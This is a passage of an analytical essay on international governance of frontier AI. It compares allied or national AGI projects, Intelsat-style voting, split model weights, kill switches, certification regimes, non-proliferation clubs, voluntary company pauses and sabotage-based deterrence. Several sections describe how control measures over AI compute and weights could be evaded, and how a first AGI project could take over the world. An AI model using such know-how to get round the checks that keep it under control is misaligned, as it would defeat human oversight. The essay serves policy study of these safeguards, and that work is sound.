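Buying the AI companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, by Belfield's estimate. Seizing them would provoke fierce opposition in Congress and the courts. Closing their frontier work by law, as MAGIC requires, costs the government less at first, but other countries would like to hire the experts who lose their jobs, and somebody has to guard or destroy the model weights. Hausenloy and colleagues do not settle who would compensate the owners.

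Belfield would use the allocation of chips instead of a purchase or a ban. Companies that joined would get access to the newest hardware and a share of the profits. Other companies could continue with smaller models or build on the project's models. Once the project moved to a new generation of chips, it could pass the old ones to licensed organisations in member countries.

This is probably the most realistic way to bring in the companies, but it is slow. Customers would already have ordered the current generation of chips when planning began, so the project would have to wait for the next. Companies that learned they might soon be unable to buy top chips would have a strong incentive to hoard them. Governments would need to limit large purchases from the day of the announcement, because hoarding could otherwise speed up the race the plan was meant to end.

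If the United States tried to build a national monopoly without its allies, Belfield argues, they might start a rival project with Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories, British and Canadian researchers and cheap Scandinavian electricity. Belfield doubts this would be easy, because several of them depend on American military protection. Even so, the possibility gives the United States a reason to include them.

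### The period before the monopoly exists

Once a coalition announces a monopoly, every government outside it knows it has limited time to act. A rival may race harder if it thinks it can still win. If it thinks it cannot win, it has three options, according to Belfield: accept American dominance, negotiate, or try coercion. Coercion could mean sanctions, cyberattacks, a blockade or the threat of military strikes.

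Some invented numbers show why the timing matters. Suppose a rival values life under somebody else's monopoly at 40. A strike that stops the project leaves it with 70, and a strike that fails leaves it with 10. If the chance of success is p, striking is better than doing nothing when

70p + 10(1 − p) > 40,

or p > 0.5. An unfinished data centre might be easy to destroy, with p at 0.7. A few years later, with better defences and copies of the weights elsewhere, p might be 0.3. The rival therefore does best to strike early or not at all.

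Now suppose the coalition offers membership, which the rival values at 60. Striking is then worthwhile only if p is above 0.83, so even the unfinished project is fairly safe. But the rival has to believe the offer. If it thinks there is an even chance that the others will expel it once the project succeeds, membership is worth only 50 and the threshold falls to 0.67, so it strikes if p is 0.7.

Belfield argues that an allied project would frighten rivals less than a national one. An American president could not easily persuade so many governments and companies to join a surprise attack without somebody finding out. The project could also tell rivals when it planned to train a model and how large the run would be. This argument is only partly convincing, because the US government still makes the decisions in Belfield's design, and rivals would fear the "clear lead" that is supposed to let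 the project take its time over safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest building the facility where any major power could destroy it. Rivals would then have less reason to strike early, because they could wait to see how the project behaved. This might suit a project that belongs to all the great powers, but the United States would be unlikely to put its best cluster there. Destroying the facility would also not destroy any weights that somebody had already copied.

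Including China would avoid some of these dangers but revive the 1946 argument about which side should make concessions first. A global project would presumably start with a register of chips and data centres. China would have to reveal how much computing power it had and where an attacker could bomb it, while American companies still held the best models.

The final handover would be harder to trust than in 1946, because a company can hand over its model weights and still keep a copy, which a country can't do with a bomb, and nobody could easily prove that it had. Chips are easier to count, so the parties could move them into joint custody in matched batches. They would still have to agree on what counts as a match, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that rivals often disagree about how strong each side is to begin with.

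Talks also take time, and both superpowers kept working on bombs throughout the negotiations of 1946. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and AI developers could change the balance of power much faster than that. A proposal that begins with a pause, as MAGIC and Joel Christoph's design both do, at least gives the parties a chance to finish negotiating before the systems under discussion are out of date.

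## One project: who controls it and what stops it taking over

A project with a monopoly on advanced AI has no rivals to restrain it, so any limits on how it uses its AI have to come from the governments that own it. Forethought, a research organisation, has drafted a detailed plan for sharing control among those governments, because the first AGI project could end up governing the world.

### How a laboratory could become a world government

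Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) assumes that developers can make an AI pursue the goals they choose. Somebody then has to choose the first AGI's goals and decide whom it obeys when its instructions are unclear. By default, the project's governing board would make these decisions, and would therefore control the AGI and all the systems that follow from it.

The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so fast that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The project might then automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Nobody could force it to hand power back, though it could still choose to, for example by publishing its model weights.

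The intelligence explosion is the weakest premise. It has to be too fast for rivals to respond and last long enough to produce an overwhelming advantage, and the project has to carry it out without relying on outsiders. Forethought says only that the evidence cannot rule this out. If each condition had an independent, even chance of holding, all three would hold one time in eight. The conditions are probably correlated, which would raise the odds, but doing without outsiders looks especially hard. A project could improve its software inside a data centre, but to build an army of robots it would need mines, factories and chips, which other countries could withhold.

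William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, has become less sure that the world needs such a project. In a footnote to the paper, he says he now thinks it more likely that the intelligence explosion will be fairly muted, and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

The risk that an AGI project becomes a world government also depends on who builds it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government can watch it and seize it. A national project has no government above it, though foreign governments could threaten war or cut off parts for making chips. A coalition would be even harder for outsiders to resist, because it has more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain. Joint ownership makes a dictatorship by one leader less likely, but makes the project more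 likely to be able to dominate everyone else. Forethought accepts this tradeoff and concentrates on how the members would control the project.

### Intelsat for AGI

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill proposes an AGI project modelled on Intelsat, the consortium of states that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States would run the project day to day, and its partners would have a say in a few important decisions. MacAskill thinks this arrangement would keep most of the benefit of an international project and that the United States might accept it.

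The nine founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that chipmaking depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, since its presence might keep China from joining later. Taiwan and China could both buy in as ordinary members.

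| Who holds equity | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has not attacked members or used more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model without the project's permission. That limit is a thousand times higher than the cap in the halt treaties, so companies could keep developing fairly large models. Members that wanted to exceed the limit would also have to let the project check that the new model was not learning to automate AI research.

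The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies could otherwise afford. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and its leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

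A simple majority of votes settles most questions, so the United States can usually decide alone. The draft treaty requires a two-thirds majority for major decisions, which include choosing the developer, limiting the AI's goals, deploying a model, releasing weights, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty.

### Counting the votes

Suppose the project has trained a new model and the American government, which has 52 votes, wants to deploy it. Those votes may or may not be enough, because the draft does not specify how much of the other equity carries votes.

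| Who can vote | Total votes | Two-thirds | Extra votes the United States needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 44.7 | None |
| Founders and all countries in good standing | 77 | 51.3 | None |
| The same, after countries buy half the equity for sale | 88.5 | 59 | 7 |
| The same, after countries buy all of it | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |

The United States needs no ally until the total passes 78. In the early years, or if companies bought most of the equity on sale, it could deploy the model or amend the treaty on its own.

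MacAskill presumably did not intend this. The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to consent to any major decision, but the draft treaty omits that condition. The treaty should include it, so that the United States would need the consent of five other founders however the equity was divided.

The condition would apply in addition to the vote count. Suppose all 100 votes are in use and the eight smaller founders have 1.875 each (the draft does not specify the split). Britain and Germany oppose deployment, while the United States and the other six founders support it. Seven of the nine founders are in favour, but together they have only 63.25 votes, so the United States still needs 3.4 more from non-founding countries.

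The United States can also block any major decision, since everyone else together has at most 48 votes. Enforcement is a major decision, so the members could never vote to enforce the treaty against the United States. Countries outside the founding group could not block a proposal the founders agreed on. Even if they bought all the available equity and voted together, they would have 33 votes, just short of the third needed.

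### What happened to American control of Intelsat

Intelsat had a safer voting rule. Its treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), lists fourteen matters, including budgets, major contracts and the type of satellite, on which a decision needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. The United States therefore needed allies however large its share was. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain urgent matters, such as launches for the first satellites, the number of extra votes needed fell to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes, so the United States could then pass these decisions with their support, and the Europeans could only delay them.

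The United States started with a 60.1% share of Intelsat, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Negotiators based the shares on international telephone traffic and counted American long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii, which helped the United States. New members would dilute the American share, but the rules kept it from falling below 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. Even so, members took most decisions unanimously.

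In return for these generous terms, the United States had to promise to renegotiate. The treaty set a target of 1 January 1970 for a permanent agreement, but the interim one stayed in force until its replacement took effect in February 1973. The permanent *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT and tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites. It also created an assembly in which each state had one vote. By 1996 the American share had fallen to 19%, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO.

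An AGI project might not follow the same path. The American share of Intelsat could fall as other countries made more use of the satellites, but the shares in MacAskill's proposal are fixed. Forethought's reason is that, after AGI, a country might be able to multiply its population quickly, with digital citizens for example, and would take over any project that gave each person a vote. But if shares are fixed, renegotiation is the only way to reduce American control.

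The allies would also have less leverage by then. The United States needed other countries to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies for as long as Intelsat operated, but it needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories only until it has enough chips or can make its own. MacAskill would require permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but the draft doesn't specify what happens if the members miss that deadline. If the old terms continued, as they did in 1970, the United States would have reason to stall. A clause that automatically cut its vote to 40% if they missed the deadline would give it a reason to negotiate.

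Intelsat's monopoly ended partly because the United States, its strongest member, stopped supporting it. In 1984 the United States authorised private companies to compete with Intelsat, which it could do without leaving the treaty. Satellites and undersea cables had improved, and some members thought Intelsat took too long to make decisions. A US Senate report later argued that no competitor in a mature market should have the privileges of an intergovernmental body, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. If American AI companies persuaded Washington to let them compete with the AGI project, the other founders could lose their monopoly in much the same way.

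### Keys, split weights and kill switches

A government that loses a vote may ignore it. The United States would host half the chips, and American companies would probably build the models, so its partners need a way to stop it from going ahead alone.

One idea is to make large training runs impossible without several governments' approval. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips that would start such a run only after several parties had digitally signed it. It compares this to nuclear weapon locks that more than one authorised person must open. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the idea as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or decided what should happen if a signatory does not respond. One silent government can stop the project if every member has to sign, but if silence counts as consent, somebody could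 get a run approved by disabling a ministry's computers. A host determined to defect would look for chips without the lock and could keep using any model the project had already trained.

MacAskill's split weights are meant to protect those models. A suitable method is Shamir's secret sharing, which can divide the key to the encrypted weights. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The project picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each member one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line and read off the 7, but one member can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which too few points reveal nothing about the key. To require six of nine founders, the project would use a curve that takes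 six points to determine.

With this rule, any four founders can keep a model locked by refusing to cooperate. That is reasonable when members disagree about releasing a new model. Refusing would be much worse if hospitals depended on the model and a data centre had to restart it.

The main weakness appears when the model is running, because the project must then decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the building can try to copy them. Chips could keep the decrypted weights in a protected area, but Ansari reports that current AI chips can do this only one at a time, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also warns that locking the weights does not stop the laboratory from misusing a model internally. Belfield expects members to want their own copies, partly because running a model nearby is faster, but a usable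 copy in each capital would defeat the purpose of splitting the weights.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests physically dividing an AI system's components among the parties that share control of it. If no party had a complete system, any of them could stop it by withdrawing its part. But a large model spread over several countries would probably be slow, and one country could shut it down during an unrelated dispute.

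Kill switches are more useful against a host that has already defected. MacAskill doubts that the United States would let foreign leaders switch off data centres on its territory, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the partners owned half the chips and the United States seized the project, they could destroy that half, but the United States would still have the other half and perhaps a copy of the weights. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed in the halt treaty, it would make up for the lost computing power in about seven and a half months, or perhaps sooner with AGI helping its researchers.

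If members deadlock, the system keeps running if they must vote to turn it off, but stops if they must regularly renew its licence. A switch based on renewal could use the chips Ansari describes, which contain thousands of small circuits that halt the chip unless they receive a fresh authorisation. If renewal needed six of nine founders, four could stop the project even if the other five wanted it to continue. However, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years for them to become widespread, so they would not be ready before about 2031.

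### Letting many states hold a deterrent

A 2026 proposal goes further, concentrating most frontier computing power in one international institution while giving its members separate ways to shut it down. Members would hold remote off-switches that a minority, perhaps 30% of them, could activate together. States with suitable missiles could also destroy the data centres, which the institution would build far from cities to limit casualties. Unlike the threats between rival projects discussed later, these measures would restrain an institution the states share.

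The low threshold helps if the strongest member takes over the institution, because the support of half the other members would not be enough to prevent a shutdown. If members are deadlocked, 30% of them can still shut the project down. But in a body of twenty states, six could threaten to shut everything down unless they received more money or computing power. The proposal allows for a higher threshold, possibly above half, which would make blackmail harder but bring back the risk that members fail to act.

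If a defector disabled the off-switches, the other states could respond only with sabotage or missiles. The proposal envisages France or Britain threatening such attacks, even against the United States, after trying milder measures. It argues that a conventional strike need not lead to nuclear war, since Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without a nuclear response. That comparison is weak, because Ukraine was already at war with Russia, whereas France would be starting a war with its ally. The threat might make a government hesitate before seizing the project, but it would be much less reliable than working off-switches.

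### A coalition of democracies or a project led by the UN

MacAskill prefers democracies partly because their leaders are less likely to want a dictatorship, and because the other governments can resist if one becomes authoritarian. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a project. The lower figure gives some support for the coalition, though 31% is still high.

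The legitimacy of the coalition is harder to defend. If every country were in good standing, India would receive about 0.9% of the equity, while the United States, with less than a quarter of India's population, would receive 52%. Forethought replies that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases representation a hundred-million-fold, while going from a few hundred million to everyone increases it only about tenfold. This argument concerns the range of moral views the project would take into account, and does little to explain why the other seven billion people should accept decisions they had almost no part in.

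A UN-led project would have a better claim to represent everyone, but its voting rules would be hard to agree on. If every country had an equal vote, a person in any of about a hundred small states would have at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. If the Security Council were in charge, vetoes could halt the project.

The coalition would almost certainly be faster to set up than a UN project. The United States chose not to negotiate Intelsat through the UN, partly because it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays. Intelsat went from a US law to a signed international agreement in two years, and the agreement needed only two governments to enter into force. AGI negotiations could be slower, since the allies have more to bargain with and the military stakes are higher. A UN project would also have to resolve the dispute between great powers that defeated the Baruch Plan.

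Moving quickly is less useful if the coalition provokes the country it leaves out. MacAskill would invite China to invest, but as an ordinary member it would not hold any part of the weights, have access to the kill switches or be able to block decisions. The project would promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, but China could not enforce that promise against a superintelligence. As Forethought acknowledges, this gives excluded countries a reason to steal the weights or attack data centres.

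The case for the coalition is therefore weakest if an intelligence explosion would let the first project rule the world, which is the scenario that motivates the coalition, because China would then have the most reason to stop the project. If the explosion is muted, leaving China out is less dangerous, but so is leaving development to several regulated companies. The coalition could reduce the problem by offering China founding membership, with its own part of the weights and its own switch, before the project is close to AGI. MacAskill assumes that the United States would refuse. He may be right, but the coalition would then protect its members from one another much better than it would protect the world from a war over the project.

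## Many projects: licences, shared standards and a closed club

States that cannot agree on who should own a single project could leave several running and agree on rules for them. Nobody would have to hand over a company or its model weights. A certification scheme would let any country host advanced AI projects if it regulated them properly. A non-proliferation regime would keep the technology in a few countries, which would compensate the rest for going without. Both designs rely on trade rules rather than threats to sabotage a rival's data centres.

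### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge how well each country regulates its own AI companies. The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how states oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to governments. If a country falls short, the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban its airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related policies.

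Imagine a Chilean company, Andes AI, wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 took. Two of the halt treaties would forbid this because they cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence at that threshold instead. Before training, Andes AI would have to tell the Chilean regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and the company or an outside tester would assess the dangers. The regulator could check that the training ran on the declared hardware and later restrict who used the model.

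Andes AI would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. The data centre would need a licence too if it had more than 1,000 advanced chips. It would have to account for every chip and turn away unlicensed customers.

These example thresholds leave a gap. A data centre with 999 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and it would need no licence and have no duty to report the run. A company that hid its training there would be breaking the law, but the regulator might never find out. Closing the gap would require a much lower limit on chips.

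Chile may not have enough experts to do all this checking. It could ask the IAIO to monitor Andes AI on its behalf, while keeping the power to impose penalties. Monitoring by the IAIO might also make foreign customers more confident. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared his agency's work to inspecting lifts, where people would trust a certificate less if it came from the building's owner.

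A second hypothetical country, Ruritania, copies the international standards into law, but its regulator approves every application. The IAIO would check how the rules work in practice as well as their wording, so Ruritania would lose its certificate. Other members would then ban products that rely on Ruritanian AI and stop selling Ruritania advanced chips.

Punishing a rule-breaker usually burdens the government that does it, so each government hopes that another will act. Trager and colleagues would avoid this problem by making the trade bans a condition of certification. Every member would already have the bans in its laws, so a government that wanted to spare Ruritania would have to get the rules changed.

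Whether the threat works depends on how many markets take part. Suppose that lax rules are worth $10 billion a year to Ruritania, and that its AI companies sell $30 billion a year abroad. (Both figures are invented.) If members account for a share s of those sales, losing its certificate costs Ruritania 30s billion. It therefore does better to comply when

30s > 10,

or when s is above one third. With members accounting for 80% of sales, Ruritania would lose $24 billion and should comply. If a country that bought half of Ruritania's exports left the scheme, the share would fall to 30% and the loss to $9 billion, so Ruritania would be better off with lax rules. Other countries in the same position might then leave too. Trager and colleagues warn of such a cascade, and think the departure of a few key markets could start it.

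The obvious danger is that the United States loses its certificate or never applies for one. Members would then have to ban American AI from their own banks and hospitals, and most would probably find an excuse not to. The scheme is therefore much better at disciplining small countries than the country with the most advanced companies.

It also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues leave out systems that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, because they expect arms control to take longer. A government could therefore escape the rules by moving a project into its defence ministry. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aeroplane, and customs officers cannot tell which model helped to design a car.

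The organisation would have trouble learning what the leading companies can do. Rival states might use its inspectors to steal secrets, so American regulators would supervise American companies and Chinese regulators would supervise Chinese ones. If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the licensing threshold should fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, but the American government would not want to explain why. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could consider a recommendation without seeing the technical reasons for it, though they admit that other states would find it less convincing.

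Certification would be most useful against careless companies and weak regulators. It could work faster than the UN Security Council, since any government could close its market immediately. In 2015, for example, Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian airliner from there crashed in the Sinai desert. But losing export markets would not deter a government that expected to have superintelligence within months.

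### A club on the nuclear model

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a non-proliferation regime they call "NPT+", after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A small group of states keeps advanced AI from spreading, agrees on norms for using it, and compensates everyone else. The compensation could be access to advanced models over the internet, so other countries could use them without holding the weights.

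A club would be easier to start than a certification scheme because it doesn't need everyone's consent. The United States imposed its controls on chip exports without a treaty, by exploiting the chip industry's dependence on American design software. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would also restrict exports. Great powers would like an arrangement that preserved their advantage, and they would not have to open their laboratories to each other. Officials would mostly track goods crossing borders, which is less intrusive than watching what people do inside a building. If a restricted system turned up where it shouldn't, investigators would have few possible suppliers to check.

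Emery-Xu and colleagues see three ways in which such a regime could fail.

**Erosion.** The technology also has peaceful uses, so countries without it lose economically and will object unless they are well compensated. Companies inside the club will also want to sell to them. The pressure to loosen the rules is strongest when the danger seems to have passed, as it did when the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced stricter Cold War controls. A club that prevented disasters for twenty years might find its rules harder to justify than at the start.

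The great powers have to enforce the rules, but they might not enforce them against their allies. If Japan started a forbidden project, the United States might tolerate it to gain a stronger ally against China. The nuclear regime worked because the superpowers made it a central part of their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening those that did not. An AI club would need similar guarantees, and governments would have to believe that their protectors would defend them against an AI-enabled attack.

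AI is probably harder to track than nuclear weapons, which South Africa managed to develop undetected. Chips are the main exception, so Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest keeping a register of them. But if advanced AI came to need only the chips that ordinary businesses depend on, few countries would accept limits on buying them.

Even if none of this happened, the members of the club would still be developing AI. The regime therefore works only if the incentive to take dangerous risks levels off as the technology matures. With nuclear weapons, it levelled off once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack. Another warhead then added little, and they could agree to cut their arsenals.

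Suppose, as an invented example, that a club has five members and each has a 1% chance of causing a global disaster in its first year. If that risk never falls and the members' risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster over 20 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If each member's risk halves every year, the chance is about 10%. Shrinking the club to two members with a constant risk helps less. The chance of disaster is then 33% after 20 years and reaches 63% after 50, so a smaller club mainly delays the danger.

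AI could level off in a similar way. Developers might learn to make one type of system safe and find that other types were only slightly more capable. They would then have little reason to risk building the others. But if a riskier system always offered a large advantage, keeping the club small would not be enough, and its members would need limits on their own work. There was no sign of levelling off in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and gave this as a reason to slow down.

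### How each would treat a newcomer

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", build frontier models together. It argues that a country without its own frontier AI must either rely on American or Chinese systems or fall behind economically and militarily. The suppliers of those systems can copy the country's data, hold back their best models or cut off the service.

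The bridge powers start with very little compute. The blueprint puts the American share of the world's AI compute at 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, China had 231,000 and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. These counts are far below the total in *How to Catch a GPU*, so the ratio is more useful. The United States had nearly 14 times as much compute as the rest of the G7 combined.

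The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip matched an H100, the five together would have about half the computing power that the blueprint estimates for the United States in 2025. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. The EU has committed more than €20 billion, which would pay for roughly one leading cluster in 2028.

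Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership could spend its money more cleverly, as the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral have done. But they concede that those companies' models performed below the frontier. They also reject following a few months behind the leaders, so these examples do not quite support their proposal.

Their argument about talent has a similar weakness. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left home long ago and now work in California. The partnership would have to attract them back with high salaries, enough chips and a project they believed in.

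Certification does not limit the number of licences, so this partnership could start work once its host countries had certificates. Somebody would still have to decide which regulator was responsible for a model trained in Germany and Canada by a body that a dozen governments owned. Those governments would be licensing their own project, so outside checks would matter more than usual. The blueprint also calls for models that members can trust for defence planning, but certification does not cover military systems.

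The partnership could also weaken the standards. Mistral has lobbied European regulators for looser rules by arguing that strict ones make it harder to catch up. A dozen governments with money in a lagging project might make the same argument inside the IAIO.

A club modelled on the NPT would probably shut the partnership out. That treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. A similar cut-off in December 2026 might admit only the United States and China. Everyone else would depend on access to the members' models, and the blueprint is meant to prevent that dependency. More generous access would not help much if the supplier could still withdraw it during a trade dispute.

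The bridge powers would have some leverage. If the Netherlands, where ASML is based, joined the partnership, it could refuse to enforce the club's export controls on chipmaking machines. The club might do better to admit the partnership as a single member. The race models suggest that an extra project usually adds risk, but one joint project would add less than several national ones.

Trying half-heartedly to keep the partnership out could be the worst choice. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state with too few chips and serious security fears may skimp on safety to keep up, and partial export controls could leave the partnership in that position. Abecassis and colleagues hope the partnership will compete on reliability instead, since hospitals and banks need systems they can trust. That would give it a commercial reason to be careful, though perhaps not if its members felt threatened.

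### The limits that companies proposed in late 2026

While governments discussed frameworks, six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement in September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

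OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the statement Altman and Brockman signed on 30 November, went further by proposing limits on the AI itself. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor what its model was doing.

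OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A better model might give it one in three, for a perplexity of 3. An agreed limit would therefore be a perplexity that a developer's models must not fall below until the developer has shown that its safeguards work.

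Perplexity scores would be a poor basis for a treaty on their own. A score depends on the text used in the test, and OpenAI's published figures were measured on its own private code. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from letting a model reason at length before it answers. A developer could therefore make its model much more capable without changing its score. Inspectors would need at least a common, secret test, and counting chips would still be easier. In a commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, but OpenAI has not yet proposed a numerical limit.

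On the same day, Anthropic announced the more concrete step of delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it kept its existing models on sale. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to safety projects.

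*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes rules for everybody. It outlines a US law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and slow development at the frontier. Amodei opposes a complete stop, partly for fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei would let individual US states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

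### Why voluntary limits are not enough

Voluntary limits have worked before. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they settled on safety measures at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. They broadly agreed on the rules and expected to resume their work soon. An AI company that slows down could lose far more than its peers' respect, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect self-regulation to fail under those conditions.

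Anthropic's lead limits how long it can wait without falling behind its rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose Anthropic is three months, or 13 weeks, ahead. If it loses six weeks of progress with each six-week delay while its rivals carry on, two delays would leave it one week ahead and a third would put it behind. A law that delayed every American company equally would leave their order unchanged.

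This probably explains why Anthropic's own waiting period is shorter than the one Amodei asks for. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters).

Voluntary limits do well on two of the tests of stability. They are easy to start, since no government has to ratify anything, and they do little damage if they collapse, since Anthropic can then begin training. They do badly on detection and punishment. If another company secretly ignored OpenAI's proposed limits, nobody would have the job of finding out or the power to stop it. Companies would usually respond by racing again, with the most careful company furthest behind.

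Amodei hopes that competition can also encourage caution. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, rival companies often take an interest in it. This may well spread practices that are easy to adopt. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

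Evaluators inside the companies could make the limits more reliable. With the same access as employees, they could confirm within days that a company had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's model requires this kind of fast monitoring. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House accord encourages other companies to take similar steps.

None of this covers Chinese developers, who would soon catch up if only American companies paused. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. That might help the two governments respond to an accident, but neither could use it to check whether the other's companies had stopped training.

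## Many projects: open research and the power to destroy a rival's compute

Certificates, export bans and voluntary limits do little to stop a great power that decides to ignore them. Two proposals leave several projects running and rely instead on each state's ability to destroy the others' data centres to keep any of them from racing ahead. In the older proposal, rivals threaten existing data centres. In the newer one, governments would open their AI research to the world and make new data centres easy for a rival to destroy.

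### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could still hit back. In their AI equivalent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They argue that AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

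Aguirre argues that rivals would feel threatened even by a superintelligence that its owner fully controlled. A worried state would begin by spying, then covertly spoil training runs or tamper with chips. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre or its power supply, first with cyberweapons and finally with missiles. The threat of such attacks limits how far ahead any one project can try to get, without requiring a treaty or limiting the number of projects.

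For the threat to work, rivals have to know where the large data centres are and roughly what is happening inside them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rivals watch 100 large training runs, one of which is a real bid for dominance. They recognise the real one 90% of the time, but also raise the alarm over 5% of the harmless ones. They can then expect about five false alarms and at most one true one, so an alarm is right only about 15% of the time. If more open data centres cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, an alarm would be right about 65% of the time.

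The owner has to know which actions would provoke an attack and recognise sabotage as a limited response, not the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to make the ladder explicit in advance and to build large data centres away from cities. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a follow-up post, argues that great powers will want each other to know where their own chips are, just as the United States wants Russia to know where its own nuclear material is. The post also concedes that the threat does not work on terrorists and other non-state groups, so states would have to keep large amounts of compute away from them.

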